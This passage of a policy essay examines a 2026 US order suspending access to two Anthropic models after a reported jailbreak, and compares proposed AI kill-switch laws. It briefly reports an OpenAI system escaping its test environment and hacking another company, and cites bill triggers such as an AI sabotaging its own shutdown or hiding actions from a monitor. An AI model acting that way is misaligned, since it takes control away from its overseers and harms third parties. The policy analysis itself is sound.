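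Access to the two models returned in stages. According to Tech Policy Press, a second letter on 26 June allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the return of public access to 1 July, although some accounts give 30 June. Mythos 5 was again available only to selected partners, and Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to the rest of them.

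Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing and research.

### The evidence and the law

The government has not published its evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had shared only verbal evidence. The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Sacks described the jailbreak as far more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

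Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models it had tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre's view makes the emergency harder to understand, although strong safeguards can still have one serious hole.

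The government did not publish its legal reasoning either. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the most likely authority is a 2018 export-control act that lets the department privately "inform" a company by letter that it needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the law fits a model's weights best, and fits much less well when a foreigner queries a model that stays on American servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law went that far.

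On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's statutory powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on that claim.

### One letter to stop, two parties to restart

One department made the decision and one company carried it out. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but a letter imposing a licence requirement does not need their formal approval. Stopping Anthropic therefore required fewer departments to agree than licensing it would have.

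Like the American president, who has sole authority over nuclear weapons, Lutnick needed nobody else's consent. But he had no code and no access to the equipment. He depended on Anthropic to obey, much as President Kravchuk of Ukraine depended on the general who commanded his missiles. If the officials' account is right, Anthropic turned down a request and then complied with a legal order within hours.

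During those 18 days, providing Fable 5 to the public required both Anthropic and the Commerce Department to cooperate, so either could prevent it, as with an American bomb assigned to an allied aircraft. The consequences of refusing were very different, though, because Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. CEPA, a think tank focused on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans.

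The order also gave the department bargaining power over other companies. An executive order that President Trump signed in early June lets AI developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow that path. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was only a request, but it would have been hard to refuse after Fable 5 disappeared.

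### Where someone can stop an AI system

Lutnick's order worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. Other incidents would require different kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes several levels at which someone could intervene. Each level has an "intervention owner" who controls the switch and may not be the model's developer. The table lists three levels and the most likely owner of each.

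| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | Disable the model for everyone | The developer, or a cloud company that offers the model |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut connections between many addresses | Network operators |
| Computing hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | The data centre's operator |

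A developer can stop a customer from misusing its model by closing the account. An AI agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing is harder to stop, and several companies may have to act together to do it. This became a practical problem in July 2026, when an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Switching off customers' access to OpenAI's models would not have stopped it, because no customer was running it.

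According to Feldgoise and colleagues, an official ordering a shutdown to stop such an incident has to find out where it is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them. Someone must then check that the halt worked. Working all this out during the incident will lose time, so a register of owners and their emergency telephone numbers might be as useful as a new legal power.

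None of these switches stops AI in general. After Anthropic disabled Fable 5, the chips that had run it could presumably run something else. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities, and Lutnick could hardly have had it withdrawn worldwide by sending a letter. Requiring weekly signatures for every chip would cover far more AI systems, but this is still a proposal.

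### Proposed powers to order a shutdown

American politicians proposed several new shutdown powers in the months after June. In October, Klaassen and Frazier complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it was still unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The table applies those questions to the June order and three proposals.

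| | June order | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | The federal government, if a court agrees |
| What they can stop | Foreigners' access to two models | Anything from one account to a whole system | Dangerous models | A model |
| When | When Commerce sees a security risk | After a serious incident | In an emergency | When catastrophe is imminent |
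| Second consent needed first | No | No | None announced | Yes, a court's |
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted | Introduced in the House | Not yet law | Under revision |

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. A company that failed to keep that ability could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

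The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the government's cybersecurity agency, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. As with NATO's nuclear consultations, those consulted would have no veto. The Homeland Security Secretary could act only after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally killing at least ten people.

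A jailbreak that revealed some software bugs would probably not qualify, so the bill might not have authorised the June order. The revenue test could also exclude the newest models. If "such technology" means one particular model, the developer of a model released this year would fall outside the law, because that model earned nothing last year. The cybersecurity agency could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

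Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal, along with a Senate bill, S. 5417, and separate House legislation from Representative Kean.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Their advice fed into a report on 18 November that recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report also recommended a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.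 Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that this wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If the override is broad, it could prevent California from creating its own power.

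### Fast orders and second opinions

The best argument for a single authority is speed. An AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers can do a lot of damage while officials seek a second approval. A mistaken halt can also be at least partly reversed, unlike a missile launch, so there is less reason to require several people to agree to it.

But the June order shows how a single authority can go wrong. The facts were in dispute, and the original report came from one company with its own commercial interests. The Pentagon was also already feuding with Anthropic. It had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic sought limits on how the military used its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, though this does not prove retaliation. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needed a trusted process to evaluate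 it, and he wants Congress to create a review agency with milder remedies than a shutdown and safeguards against industry capture.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that every AI model has vulnerabilities and asks whether the federal government may now switch off any model in which somebody reports one. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes further and argues that a compulsory switch is itself dangerous. Sastry and colleagues had already made the narrower point that an attacker might use remote off-switches on chips.

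A second authority checks the first only if the first needs its consent. If Congress and California each created a shutdown power, either government could halt a model alone. To use invented figures, suppose each government, deciding independently, would wrongly order a halt in 5% of years and rightly order one in 60% of emergencies. With separate powers, at least one would wrongly order a halt in nearly 10% of years and rightly order one in 84% of emergencies. If both had to agree, those figures would fall to 0.25% and 36%.

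Anthropic's draft requires consent before any halt. A judge would probably have demanded better evidence than the government had shown Anthropic by 12 June. But the requirement could also delay a justified halt, and "imminent catastrophic risk" is a high standard for an incident that is serious but not catastrophic. Anthropic is also one of the companies the law would restrain, so it has an interest in a high standard.

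Under the House bill, review comes after the halt. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but its system would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused and the system would remain off. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Congress could reverse that default by letting one official order a halt immediately, with the order expiring after a few days unless a court or an independent agency extended it. With a five-day limit, the Commerce Department would have had until 17 June to convince the court or agency that Fable 5 should stay off.
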